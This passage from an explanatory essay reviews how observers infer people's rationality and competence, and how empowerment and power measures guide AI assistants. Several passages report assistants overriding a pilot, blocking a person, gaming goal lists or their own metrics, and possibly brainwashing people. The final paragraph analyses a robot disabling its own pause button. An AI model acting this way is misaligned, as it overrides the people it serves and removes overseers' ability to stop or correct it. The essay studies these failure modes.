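They also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose Ana once picks an option worth 1 point less than the alternative. With a β of 2, this mistake has a probability of 0.12 under her true reward. With a β of 10, the probability is 0.00005, so the observer would nearly rule out her true reward because of one mistake. If β is too low, the observer learns more slowly.

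The method needs two assumptions. The first is that people adopt the reward they are told to pursue. Ghosal and colleagues admit that their experiments assume one can "incept" a reward into somebody's head. A person who is told to care about blue squares but doesn't will play carelessly, and the calibration will record her as irrational. The experiments that paid students for correct answers had the same weakness.

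The second assumption is that β stays the same when the person goes back to pursuing her own reward. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who think too little about the future and found that the best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward. For simulated people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, β varied across rewards, and calibrating it was no better than using the default.

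They also tried the method on seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They used four of the rewards for calibration and the fifth for testing. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard to give, and calibration helped with these. People made so few mistakes in the comparisons that β hardly mattered. Seven people are too few to show how far β carries over in general, and since the experimenters supplied all five rewards, the study didn't test whether β carries over to a person's own reward.

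If Ana adopts the reward, her success rate at the calibration task already measures her competence at it, so an observer who wants to know only that doesn't need β. An observer needs the second assumption only to extend the result to goals she has not been asked to pursue.

### What later work does with β

Much of the work since then still treats β as a setting. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current methods of its kind require the designer to specify it. In its tests, with experts ranging from random to optimal, the best results with little data came from a β below the true one, which supports the advice to err on the low side when choosing β.

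Other researchers let β vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, describes a common approach that gives each judge their own β, and newer work in which β also depends on the context or the judge's characteristics. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), paid workers compare pairs of items, and the method estimates the items' values and each worker's β together. Because all the workers judge the same items, their choices show how reliable they are relative to one another. If Ana's log-odds of picking the better item are always twice Ben's, her β is twice his. The overall scale still has to be set by convention.

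That paper calls the list of βs the workers' "competency", but a β of 0, like a d′ of 0 in the hearing test, may just mean that a worker isn't trying. The paper also allows β to be negative, for workers who tend to pick the worse item. Reversing the sign of every item's value and every worker's β then leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the sign-reversed pair is possible again. Ruling it out requires an assumption, such as that most workers are trying to pick the better item.

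β can also differ between features of a single choice. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes robots that learn from demonstrations, then direct the demonstrator's attention to features she may have neglected and collect more. The method uses one set of βs before and another set after, but assumes that what she wants stays the same. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons. The robot chooses which features a question is about and sets β to 0 for a feature that it assumes the person will ignore. These βs are assumptions about attention, and the person's answers don't test them directly.

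Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go as far as a separate β for each answer. One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that a given answer shows such a bias, call this probability D, and set

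β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ (here just a number) is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. They report that systems trained this way prefer biased answers less often, even when most of the training answers are biased.

This β depends on which answer the person gave, but in the noisy-choice formula the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1 only if both use the same β. It is therefore a weight for how far the learner should trust each answer, and no longer describes how the person chooses. Such a weight may well be useful, but the language model's judgment of what counts as a bias then serves as a normative assumption.

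In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward between the options, β measures how much attention the person gives to that comparison, and η is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or one may be much better in a way that few people notice, which he calls "hard because hidden". He proves that reward, attention and such tendencies generally can't be inferred separately from choices alone.

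The danger is greatest when a standard method assumes that attention is equal across all comparisons. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. In a hundred comparisons of each pair, people choose A over B 52 times, A over C 55 times, and B over C 73 times. The majority picks the better option in each pair, but B has 121 wins in total and A has only 107. The usual method assumes a single β, so when every pair is compared equally often, it ranks the options by total wins and puts B first.

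How much an observer can still learn depends on how freely β and η may vary. If all comparisons share a single β, the choices determine the relative sizes of the gaps. If each comparison has its own positive β and there are no other tendencies, the choices determine only the order of the options. If η may also vary freely, any reward fits any choices, as in Theorem 1.

Xing finds that evidence beyond the choices themselves helps somewhat. In data on simple perceptual judgements, the time people took to answer gave information about the size of the difference that their individual answers didn't. As with response times on exams, this helps only if people are trying.

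### Planning budgets in chess

A model with a single β doesn't distinguish mistakes on hard problems from mistakes on easy ones. If two routes are equally long and lead to equally good exits, the noisy-choice formula gives them equal probability, even if finding one of them takes a complicated search.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) replaces β with a *budget*, the amount of searching a person does before she acts. Suppose someone in a maze heads for an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though the star is no further away. No fixed pair of rewards would make a perfect planner do both, but a planner who can look only a few steps ahead would. A friend who knew she had this limit could help her with a hint about the first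 turn.

They first checked the method on artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with a fitted β. But the agents searched exactly as the method assumes. The remaining errors seem to have come from the estimated rewards, so even under these ideal conditions the agents' budgets were easier to recover than their rewards.

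Jacob and colleagues studied real mistakes in human chess games. They assumed that every player wants to win and searches a growing tree of possible continuations, so a player's budget is the number of positions they examine. They trained a model of human play on about 6 million moves and estimated budgets from another 75,000. The estimated budgets were larger for higher-rated players, for players facing higher-rated opponents, and in games that allowed more time. Players' ratings come from their results and not from this model, so the link between a player's rating and budget is good evidence that the budgets measure something real. The gain in prediction was small. The model got about 44.2% of moves right, compared with 43.6% when everyone had the same budget and 42.1% with no search.

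The inference assumes that the player wants to win. It would assign a small budget to a grandmother who leaves her queen on purpose where her grandson can take it. Such cases are probably rare in rated games between strangers, so chess is useful for studying ability. It is a poor guide to everyday life because people's goals vary more there.

The link with the opponent's strength also shows that the budget measures how much a player searched, not simply how much she could have searched. She thinks harder against a higher-rated opponent, but she doesn't become cleverer. A small budget may therefore mean that she can't look further ahead or that she doesn't think the game is worth the effort.

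### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

People also act on false beliefs and give in to temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model both with one family of planners and infer them together with preferences.

Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. They distinguish "naive" people, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from "sophisticated" people, who do.

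Their example is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A man takes the shortest route towards the café, which leads him past the second doughnut shop, and he goes in. If he had just wanted doughnuts, he would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. He may have failed to foresee the temptation and given in to it. He may not know that the first branch is open, or he may like the second one better. Another person takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

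Given the route, the method calculates the probability of different combinations of beliefs, preferences, impatience, naivety and random noise. One route rarely singles out an explanation, but it limits which of these can go together. For example, if the first man is naive, he must value the café more than the doughnuts, because he set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walkers had accurate beliefs and had seen them favour the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the first route and avoiding temptation as the best for the second. In another experiment, 31 people explained the first route and 40 explained the second in their own words, without this background. For both routes, the three kinds of explanation that people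 gave most often were also the three most probable under the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits only a narrow range of values, both in people's answers and in the model.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the same person take three walks, two ending with doughnuts and one at the café. Of the 50, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. The closeness of these figures is only limited support for the model, because with 50 people, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The figures also measure different things, since if everybody had thought the walker was 59% likely to prefer the café, everybody would have chosen it. The experiment shows that many people don't simply count choices, because a count would have favoured the doughnuts.

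Joint models don't settle which of a person's traits belong to the reward and which to the planner. To find the naive man's competence at reaching the café, we give his planner a reward for the café alone. The doughnuts then have no value and can't tempt him, so apart from random noise his competence is 1, even though he never got there. That is the right answer if the question is whether he can find the way. To find out whether he can get past the doughnut shop, we have to keep his liking for doughnuts in the model.

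### How irrationality can reveal more

The simulations and proofs in *Human irrationality* show that an observer can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. In the clearest case, a person chooses between an option worth θ points, where θ is a positive whole number, and one worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first, whatever θ is, so her choices reveal nothing about its size. A noisy chooser with a β of 0.5 takes it 62% of the time if θ is 1, 73% if it is 2 and 88% if it is 4, so enough choices reveal θ exactly.

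The proof assumes that the observer knows β. If the observer doesn't, 88% fits θ = 4 with β = 0.5 just as well as θ = 1 with β = 2, the same ambiguity as in Ana's case.

Systematic mistakes can also reveal what a person wants. Researchers simulated a driver who wanted to merge between two cars and keep up her speed, and they gave her four different levels of concern for speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way regardless of the level, so an observer learned almost nothing about her concern for speed. When she planned only three steps ahead, she swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed and merged otherwise. This difference gave the observer about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

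An observer can use this information only if he has the right kind of model of the person's mistakes. A shortsighted person may go for a small nearby reward because she can't see the larger one further off. If the observer assumes her mistakes are random, he will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In these simulations, treating systematic mistakes as random could give worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour. But knowing that a person was shortsighted, even without knowing how shortsighted, often gave better results than assuming random mistakes.

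### How people weigh rewards against costs

People make something like this joint inference every day. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) call their account of it the *naive utility calculus*. An observer assumes that other people act when an action's reward to them exceeds its cost, and that they prefer the action whose reward exceeds its cost by the most. Costs include effort, so they depend on competence. The observer therefore infers that someone who goes to great trouble for a thing wants it very much, and that someone who passes up a thing she is known to love would have found it hard to get.

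Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015), in *Not So Innocent*, tested whether toddlers reason like this. The children watched two puppets play with a musical toy. One puppet made it play immediately, and the other needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused a request to help someone else make it play. The children still tended to prefer the more competent puppet, but when asked which was nicer, they tended to choose the less competent one.

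The calculus explains this answer. Suppose helping takes the competent puppet 1 unit of effort and the clumsy one 5. A puppet that refuses must value helping at less than the effort it takes. The competent puppet therefore values it at less than 1, while the clumsy one may value it at anything up to 5. Refusing is thus stronger evidence of unwillingness when helping would have been easy.

The children in effect calibrated the puppets as Ghosal and colleagues calibrate people. They learned about ability while both puppets seemed to want the music, then used what they had learned to interpret a refusal. Their inference needs the same two assumptions, that both puppets were really trying at first and that the puppets' abilities hadn't changed since. In other experiments published the same year, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that children of five and six can infer what others can do from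 what they like, and the reverse.

### Unwilling or unable?

Much younger children respond to the difference. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling Versus Unable*, had a woman hand toys to infants across a table. On some trials she was unwilling to give the infant the toy, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. On others she seemed unable to, for example because she dropped it by accident. The infant didn't get the toy in either case, but infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Infants of 6 months showed no such difference.

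Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had done a similar experiment with chimpanzees, in which a person did not give them food, either because he was unwilling or because he tried and failed. The chimpanzees did more to get the food, and left sooner, when he was unwilling. They had not been trained to do this.

Neither result proves that infants or chimpanzees have an idea of ability. They may have learned only that a teasing gesture usually means no food and that fumbling usually means food is coming. An experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, which Jacob and colleagues cite, suggests a richer understanding in somewhat older children. Eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart, and many then pulled it apart themselves, although they had never seen anyone succeed.

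These judgements depend on several assumptions that people seem to share, which together exclude the degenerate pairs. Visible effort towards a goal is a sign of wanting it. People don't usually turn down things they want and could get with little trouble. What was hard for someone a minute ago is still hard for her now. And people generally know what their options are, unless there is some sign that they don't.

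The assumptions must be roughly right much of the time, or people would be worse than they are at predicting one another. But agreement between observers is little further evidence for them, because observers who share an assumption don't make errors independently. For example, fifty library visitors who see Ana walk past the open staircase every day may all conclude that she doesn't like stairs. None of them would think of the closure sign that came down months ago, which may have left her believing the staircase is still closed.

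Researchers who test their methods against human judgement also face this problem. Evans and colleagues chose simple, familiar scenes because they assumed that people are good at understanding others in such scenes. They list finding another standard to test against as a priority for further work.

In the experiment with the infants, too, the shared judgement was wrong in one respect. The woman who dropped the toy was following a script. She could have handed it over but had decided beforehand not to. The infants who waited more patiently for her misread both her ability and her intentions, as most adults would have in their place.

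## AI assistants that measure what people can do

A machine that protects people's abilities, as Heitzig and Potham propose, has to judge what people can do and put a number on it. Researchers have suggested several such numbers. Some come close to best attainable chance, others to competence or performance, and they differ in how much they assume about the person. (The calculations about Ana, and other worked figures that no source is named for, are original.)

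### Counting the futures a person could bring about

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as a drive for agents that have no particular goal. Later researchers applied it to the people whom a machine is supposed to help. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The person's actions go in, later states of the world come out, and the channel's capacity is the most that those states could reveal about the actions:

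E = max I(A; S).

Here A is her sequence of actions and S is the state some fixed number of steps later. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about A by seeing S. The maximum runs over every way she might choose her actions, including at random.

If she faces four doors that lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every door led to a room picked at random, you couldn't tell anything about which door she took from the room she ended up in, and her empowerment would be 0. When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures she can produce.

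Like best attainable chance, empowerment takes a maximum over everything a person could physically do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that the behaviour that reaches this maximum is used only to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do. If each of Lizzie's hundred buttons does something different, her empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even though she doesn't know what any of them does.

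Unlike best attainable chance, however, empowerment doesn't depend on a particular goal. If Ana's knees are sound, she can reach the reading room by the lift or by the stairs, which gives her two distinguishable futures, or 1 bit of empowerment. If her knees would give way on the stairs, she can reach the reading room by the lift or end up sitting on the first landing. That is also two futures and 1 bit, so her empowerment doesn't reflect her injury.

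### Measures based on random or current behaviour

Channel capacity is hard to compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues gave an assistant a bonus for human empowerment, calculated from a proxy. Heitzig and Potham describe the proxy as the variance of the final states that a person would reach by acting at random.

This proxy measures what would happen to someone with a rationality coefficient of 0, which doesn't match any of the three senses of capability. Suppose a room lies beyond ten junctions, each with one right turn and one wrong one. A random walker gets there on average once in 1,024 attempts, so the room adds little to the variance, although someone who knows the way gets there every time. Ice on the floor could raise the variance by scattering people more widely, without giving them more control over where they end up.

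Du and colleagues tested their assistant as a co-pilot in a simulated moon landing. When they gave the bonus too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, uses a count of the states a person can reach, and its assistant had a similar problem. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, describes their test in a simple maze. The assistant opened a door and got out of the way when it planned far enough ahead, but when it looked only a few steps ahead, it blocked the person from entering a narrow tunnel with few options inside, although her reward was at the far end.

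Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) measure the influence of a person's actions under the policy she currently follows, instead of maximising over policies, so their measure is closer to performance. They estimate it from data without inferring what she wants. If Ana takes the stairs and the lift equally often, the way she arrives reveals 1 bit about her choice. If she takes the stairs one morning in ten, it reveals 0.47 bits, and if she always takes the lift, it reveals nothing. An assistant that maximised this quantity would gain nothing by keeping the stairs unlocked for an Ana who never uses them, even though she might need them one day.

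### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. For each goal g that a person might have, they take her competence C(g), discounted so that reaching the goal sooner counts for more. They combine these values into her *power*, measured in bits:

W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and they recommend ζ = 2. The sum acts as an effective number of goals. Two goals that she would certainly reach give 2, or 1 bit. Four goals that she would reach half the time give 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits. Any ζ above 1 favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones in this way.

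*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their August 2026 statement of the approach, derives the formula from axioms. Two of the axioms are that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that a person's powers in two unrelated situations add up. The argument for ζ = 2 is mostly one of symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has a power of log₂ k. If each outcome instead occurs with probability 1/k whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. Nothing about people requires this tidy convention, and the choice of ζ affects how much an assistant sacrifices to make options reliable.

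The formula needs a competence for every goal, including goals the person has never had. The 2025 version calculates them from a model of how she acts:

π(g) = ν π⁰ + (1 − ν) × (noisy choice with coefficient β).

With probability ν she follows a habit π⁰, which can reflect social norms. Otherwise she chooses noisily, favouring actions she thinks will help more with g, given what she expects other people to do. The assistant predicts her actions from her expectations, but calculates her chance of success from its own expectations of what the others will do. If Ana wrongly thinks that the porter won't let her into the goods lift, she is unlikely to try it, so her competence at using it is low.

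The model also assumes that the person expects the assistant to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham say they include this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. Because people in the model plan for the worst, the assistant can raise their calculated power by making binding promises. This may be a good way to get an assistant to make promises, but it makes the calculated competence partly a design choice rather than purely an estimate of what people can do. *A Fair Objective* moves most of this model to an appendix, where it serves as one example, and lets the designer supply any account of how people would act for each goal.

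The model allows only a restricted family of planners, but even within that family, very different competences can fit the same behaviour. Suppose Ana wants to take the lift and does so on 95% of mornings. She may take the lift out of habit 60% of the time, whatever she wants, and otherwise choose with a β of 2, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.95. Or she may have no such habit and choose with a β of 3, which also gives 0.95. If she wanted the stairs instead, she would take them 35% of the time on the first account and 95% on the second. If we count the two routes as her possible goals, her power is 0.04 bits on the first account and 0.86 bits on the second.

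Heitzig and Potham suggest that β could be estimated from observations, and cite work that classifies people's mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Workload may well affect how reliably people choose, but researchers would still have to convert a workload reading into a value of β, which raises the calibration difficulties described earlier.

The next table compares three of the measures in a case where Ana always takes the lift. Anyone with sound knees who starts up the stairs arrives. If Ana believed the stairs were closed and cared only about climbing them, she would ask at the desk one day in five. Her two possible goals are to arrive by the stairs and to end up with any other outcome.

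| Why Ana takes the lift | Channel capacity | Influence under her current policy | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her knees would give way | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| She prefers the lift | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| She believes the stairs are closed | 1 bit | 0 | 0.06 bits |

Only the last column distinguishes the three, and it does so because each row's explanation already specifies her competence. An assistant that had watched her take the lift every morning couldn't determine which row to use.

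An assistant's assumptions about what a person can do sometimes hardly matter. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person from part of the space. The robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. With the door locked, her best attainable chance of reaching anything behind it was 0, so opening it was right under almost any assumption about how well she could navigate. The assistant has no such clue when the route, such as a staircase, is already open.

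### Does empowerment need a model of the person?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mainly argues that knowledge, health and wealth help with nearly every long-term goal, so an AI could serve people by increasing their empowerment, without a detailed model of their values. This does not show that the AI needs no model of the person at all, even though the formula for channel capacity has no term for how she reasons and treats her as a black box that might produce any sequence of actions.

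The essay acknowledges this problem. There is some string of characters you could type today that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Because you are able to type it, the money is as accessible to you as your own bank account in terms of channel capacity, but nobody can feasibly work out what the string is. The case is like Lizzie's prize with vastly more buttons, since the best attainable chance is 1 and competence is practically 0. The essay suggests counting only futures that an agent could realistically reach, using a model of what the agent can compute. For a person, that model is an account of her planner.

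So the essay's proposal avoids learning people's rewards but still requires learning how they plan. The essay's author doesn't think this matters much for safety, because any powerful AI will need a realistic model of itself anyway and can use that as a template for modelling others.

An assistant that can search millions of plans a second would model Ana poorly if it used its own abilities as a template, though, because it would assume she could find plans that she never could. The author expects evidence about each individual to correct the template, but Ana's behaviour shows little about how she would pursue goals she has never had.

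In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes doubted that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment just by being intelligent. He wrote that he is intelligent and has the concept, but has no idea how somebody would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He preferred that people work out a formula themselves and teach it to the AI with many examples. The turtle is a good test because its owner can't say what the turtle could do with the money without deciding what goals it might have and how it would pursue them.

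Byrnes also doubted that training would reliably produce a wish to help. A person distressed to learn that someone is helpless may help, but may also avoid thinking about them or stop seeing them as someone who matters.

His last objection was that an AI that maximised human empowerment might not be good for people. It would aim for them to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also brainwash people into wanting more power, so that they would become better at acquiring resources. The essay's author replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to produce the wealth itself, and that designers could use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

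That reply makes brainwashing less likely but doesn't make it count as a loss. Heitzig and Potham's formula has the same gap, because it sums over possible goals regardless of which ones the person holds. If an assistant changed what Ana wants but left her equally competent at everything, her power, as the formula measures it, would stay the same.

### When more influence means fewer goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how channel capacity and goal-based power are related. Let G be the goal a person is pursuing, which an observer doesn't know, and let ξ be the whole sequence of states that follows. Then

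B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E.

E, on the right, is channel capacity, in a version that lets the person react to events as they unfold. I(A → ξ) is the information that her actual behaviour puts into the sequence of states. It can't exceed E, because E is the maximum of this quantity over a set of behaviours that includes her actual one. I(G; ξ), called *goal revelation*, is how much the observer learns about her goal by watching what happens. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so goal revelation can't exceed I(A → ξ).

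B is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. If people usually reach the goal they are pursuing, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome. This assumes that the goals are equally likely beforehand and that no sequence of states satisfies two of them.

High competence across many goals guarantees high channel capacity, but high channel capacity doesn't guarantee any level of competence. The paper's example has four rooms, seven switches and three time steps. The person wants to enter one particular room, and a robot can make either the switches or the doors work.

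- With the switches working, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable futures, or 9 bits. She can't enter any room, so her competence at every goal is 0.
- With the doors working, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That gives 13 futures, or 3.70 bits. Her competence at every goal is 1.

A robot that maximised channel capacity would give her the switches. Adding switches or time can make its mistake arbitrarily large.

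Goal-based power is 2 bits for the doors and minus infinity for the switches, which is the right answer here, but only because the list of goals includes the rooms and leaves out the switches. An appendix to *A Fair Objective* considers treating every possible state as a goal, to avoid such lists. Suppose the robot did this for the final states in the example. In three steps, the person could leave the switches in any of 64 arrangements, for a power of 6 bits. With the doors working, she could finish in one of four rooms or outside, for a power of 2.32 bits. The robot would again choose the switches. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes count, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximised power could also game the choice of goals.

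Goal revelation is no substitute for competence either, because it stays the same when the outcomes of different goals are swapped. Suppose a person has two possible goals and reaches whichever she pursues 90% of the time. If somebody rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal brings about the other, she never gets what she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. John's lift, whose two buttons are wired the wrong way round, is a similar case. An observer who knows about the wiring can tell from the floor where John arrives which floor he wanted, even though John never reaches the floor he wanted.

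These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a goal and nobody had rewired anything. They compared the situations in groups of fifty. Channel capacity and goal revelation ranked the same situation highest in 58% of groups, and goal revelation and B did so in 42%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of fifty only 2% of the time, so the agreement is much stronger than the paper's comparison to a coin toss suggests. In ordinary conditions the measures predict one another fairly well. The danger is that a machine searching for the highest-scoring situation may find one of the extreme cases. The paper discloses that an AI model carried out the derivations and drafted the text under an author's direction, but anyone can check the example of the switches and doors by hand.

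### What interaction logs can and cannot show

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the competences in Heitzig and Potham's formula as "counterfactual parameters that a log cannot estimate". A log records what people did with the goals they had, but the formula depends on what they would do with every goal on the list. A robot that computes power therefore needs a model of how people act, and any guarantee applies to real people only as far as that model is accurate. Their point agrees with the counterpart theorem, but they state it as a limitation of their method and don't prove that behaviour leaves competence undetermined.

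For systems already in use they propose a different calculation, based on two averages. One is the proportion P of interactions in which people reach the goal they are pursuing. The other is the average number K of goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anybody intended it. If there are N goals on the list, K/N is the success rate that chance alone would give. Goal revelation is then at least

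P log₂ (P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N)),

which measures how far the success rate differs from chance.

Suppose a system can serve four goals, each interaction satisfies exactly one of them, and people get what they want 80% of the time. With P = 0.8 and K/N = 0.25, goal revelation is at least 0.96 bits. A fall in this figure from one month to the next could be a sign that people were losing control of the system. But the formula gives a positive figure whether P is above or below K/N. If people never got what they wanted and always got one of the other three things, it would still give 0.42 bits, so whoever monitors the system needs to look at P as well.

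To calculate P, the log must record which goal each person was pursuing. If the system's operators infer the goal from the outcome, every interaction counts as a success, so P is 1 and the formula gives its maximum of 2 bits, however badly people are doing. The operators could ask people what they wanted, which works if the answers are honest. They could also rely on the commands people gave, but someone who has learned that a system can't do something may no longer ask for it.

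Even with perfect labels, P covers only the goals that people pursue. If Ana stops trying to climb the stairs, her failures disappear from the log and the average may improve. This is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting a gradual loss of control, because people who lose an ability may also stop trying to use it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the calculation for monitoring. They advise against training a system to increase the calculated value, because training a system on its own measurement can reward it for distorting the measurement.

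### The cost of misjudging people

Suppose an assistant can give someone either eight options that take skill to use or three simple ones that anybody can use, and each option serves a different goal. With ζ = 2, a person who always succeeds with the eight options has a power of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while someone who succeeds half the time has log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. With the three simple options, both have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

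| The person's competence at the harder options | Power with eight harder options | Power with three simple options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

An assistant that maximises power should offer the eight options if the person's competence is above √(3/8), or about 0.61, and the three otherwise. The less skilled person loses 0.58 bits if the assistant overestimates her, and the skilled person loses 1.42 bits if it underestimates her. Her behaviour may not show whether her competence is above this threshold. Suppose the assistant has seen her reach each of the eight goals 30% of the time while she was pursuing other things. Under the monotonicity assumption, her competence is somewhere between 0.3 and 1, so it could be on either side of 0.61.

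The assistant could act on probabilities instead. If it maximises expected bits, it should offer the eight options whenever the chance that she is the skilled person exceeds 29%. Heitzig and Potham's full objective, with its three aversion parameters set to 1, minimises the expected value of 2^(−W). This is more cautious and raises the threshold to 44%. In both cases, the probability has to come from outside the formula.

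Underestimating people is the worse mistake in this example, but in other cases overestimating them is worse. *A Fair Objective* considers a robot that must decide how many times to ask for confirmation of an order. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay is slightly undesirable, the robot should ask once. If the order and the confirmation disagree, they start again, and people end up with what they wanted about 99% of the time. A robot that wrongly put the error rate at 1% wouldn't ask, and people would get the wrong thing 10% of the time. If the robot instead underestimated careful people, they would only have to answer an unnecessary question.

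The best size for a menu also depends on the estimate of β. If each of k options serves a different goal and the person chooses noisily, her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is 6 options for a β of 2 and 19 for a β of 3. Someone with a β of 2 picks the option she wants 60% of the time from a menu of 6, but only 29% of the time from a menu of 19.

An assistant that never learns people's goals may not notice that it has overestimated what they can do. When Ana picks the wrong item from a menu of 19, the assistant sees the same thing it would see if she had wanted that item. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to people with less power. With the relevant parameter at 1, raising somebody from 1 bit to 2 counts four times as much as raising them from 3 bits to 4. If Ana has 1 bit and the assistant thinks she has 3, it may help her too little when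 it divides its efforts among several people. The assistant provides the means of self-harm only when it predicts that she will probably not harm herself, so overestimating her abilities might also lead it to hand her something dangerous.

Heitzig and Potham warn about "wishful thinking" in the machine's model of human behaviour. A machine that is scored on how much power people have gets a higher score if its model rates them as competent. If the same training process shapes both the model and the machine's choices, the model may come to overestimate people's competence. Training the two separately would help, and so would testing the model on people who have told the experimenters what they were trying to do.

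When an assistant underestimates a person, it can limit her options in ways that keep the error from being corrected, and lack of practice may eventually make the estimate true. If the assistant offers only the three simple options, nobody sees how she would have managed with the eight harder ones, and her performance at the goals those harder options serve may fall to 0. If an assistant always sends the lift down for Ana and keeps the staircase locked for her safety, she has no chance to show that she can climb.

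The assistant's estimate of how people manage without it affects whether they can switch it off. *A Fair Objective* analyses a robot that can disable its own pause button. While the robot is paused, the person loses the d bits of extra power that its help gives her. If she has plenty of power either way, the robot leaves the button working only if the probability that she presses it at any step is below about 1/d. That limit is about a half at d = 2 and about one in ten at d = 10, where a simulation in the paper puts it near one in eleven. A robot that underestimated what people can do on their own would overestimate d, and might disable the button when, by its own objective, it should have left it working.
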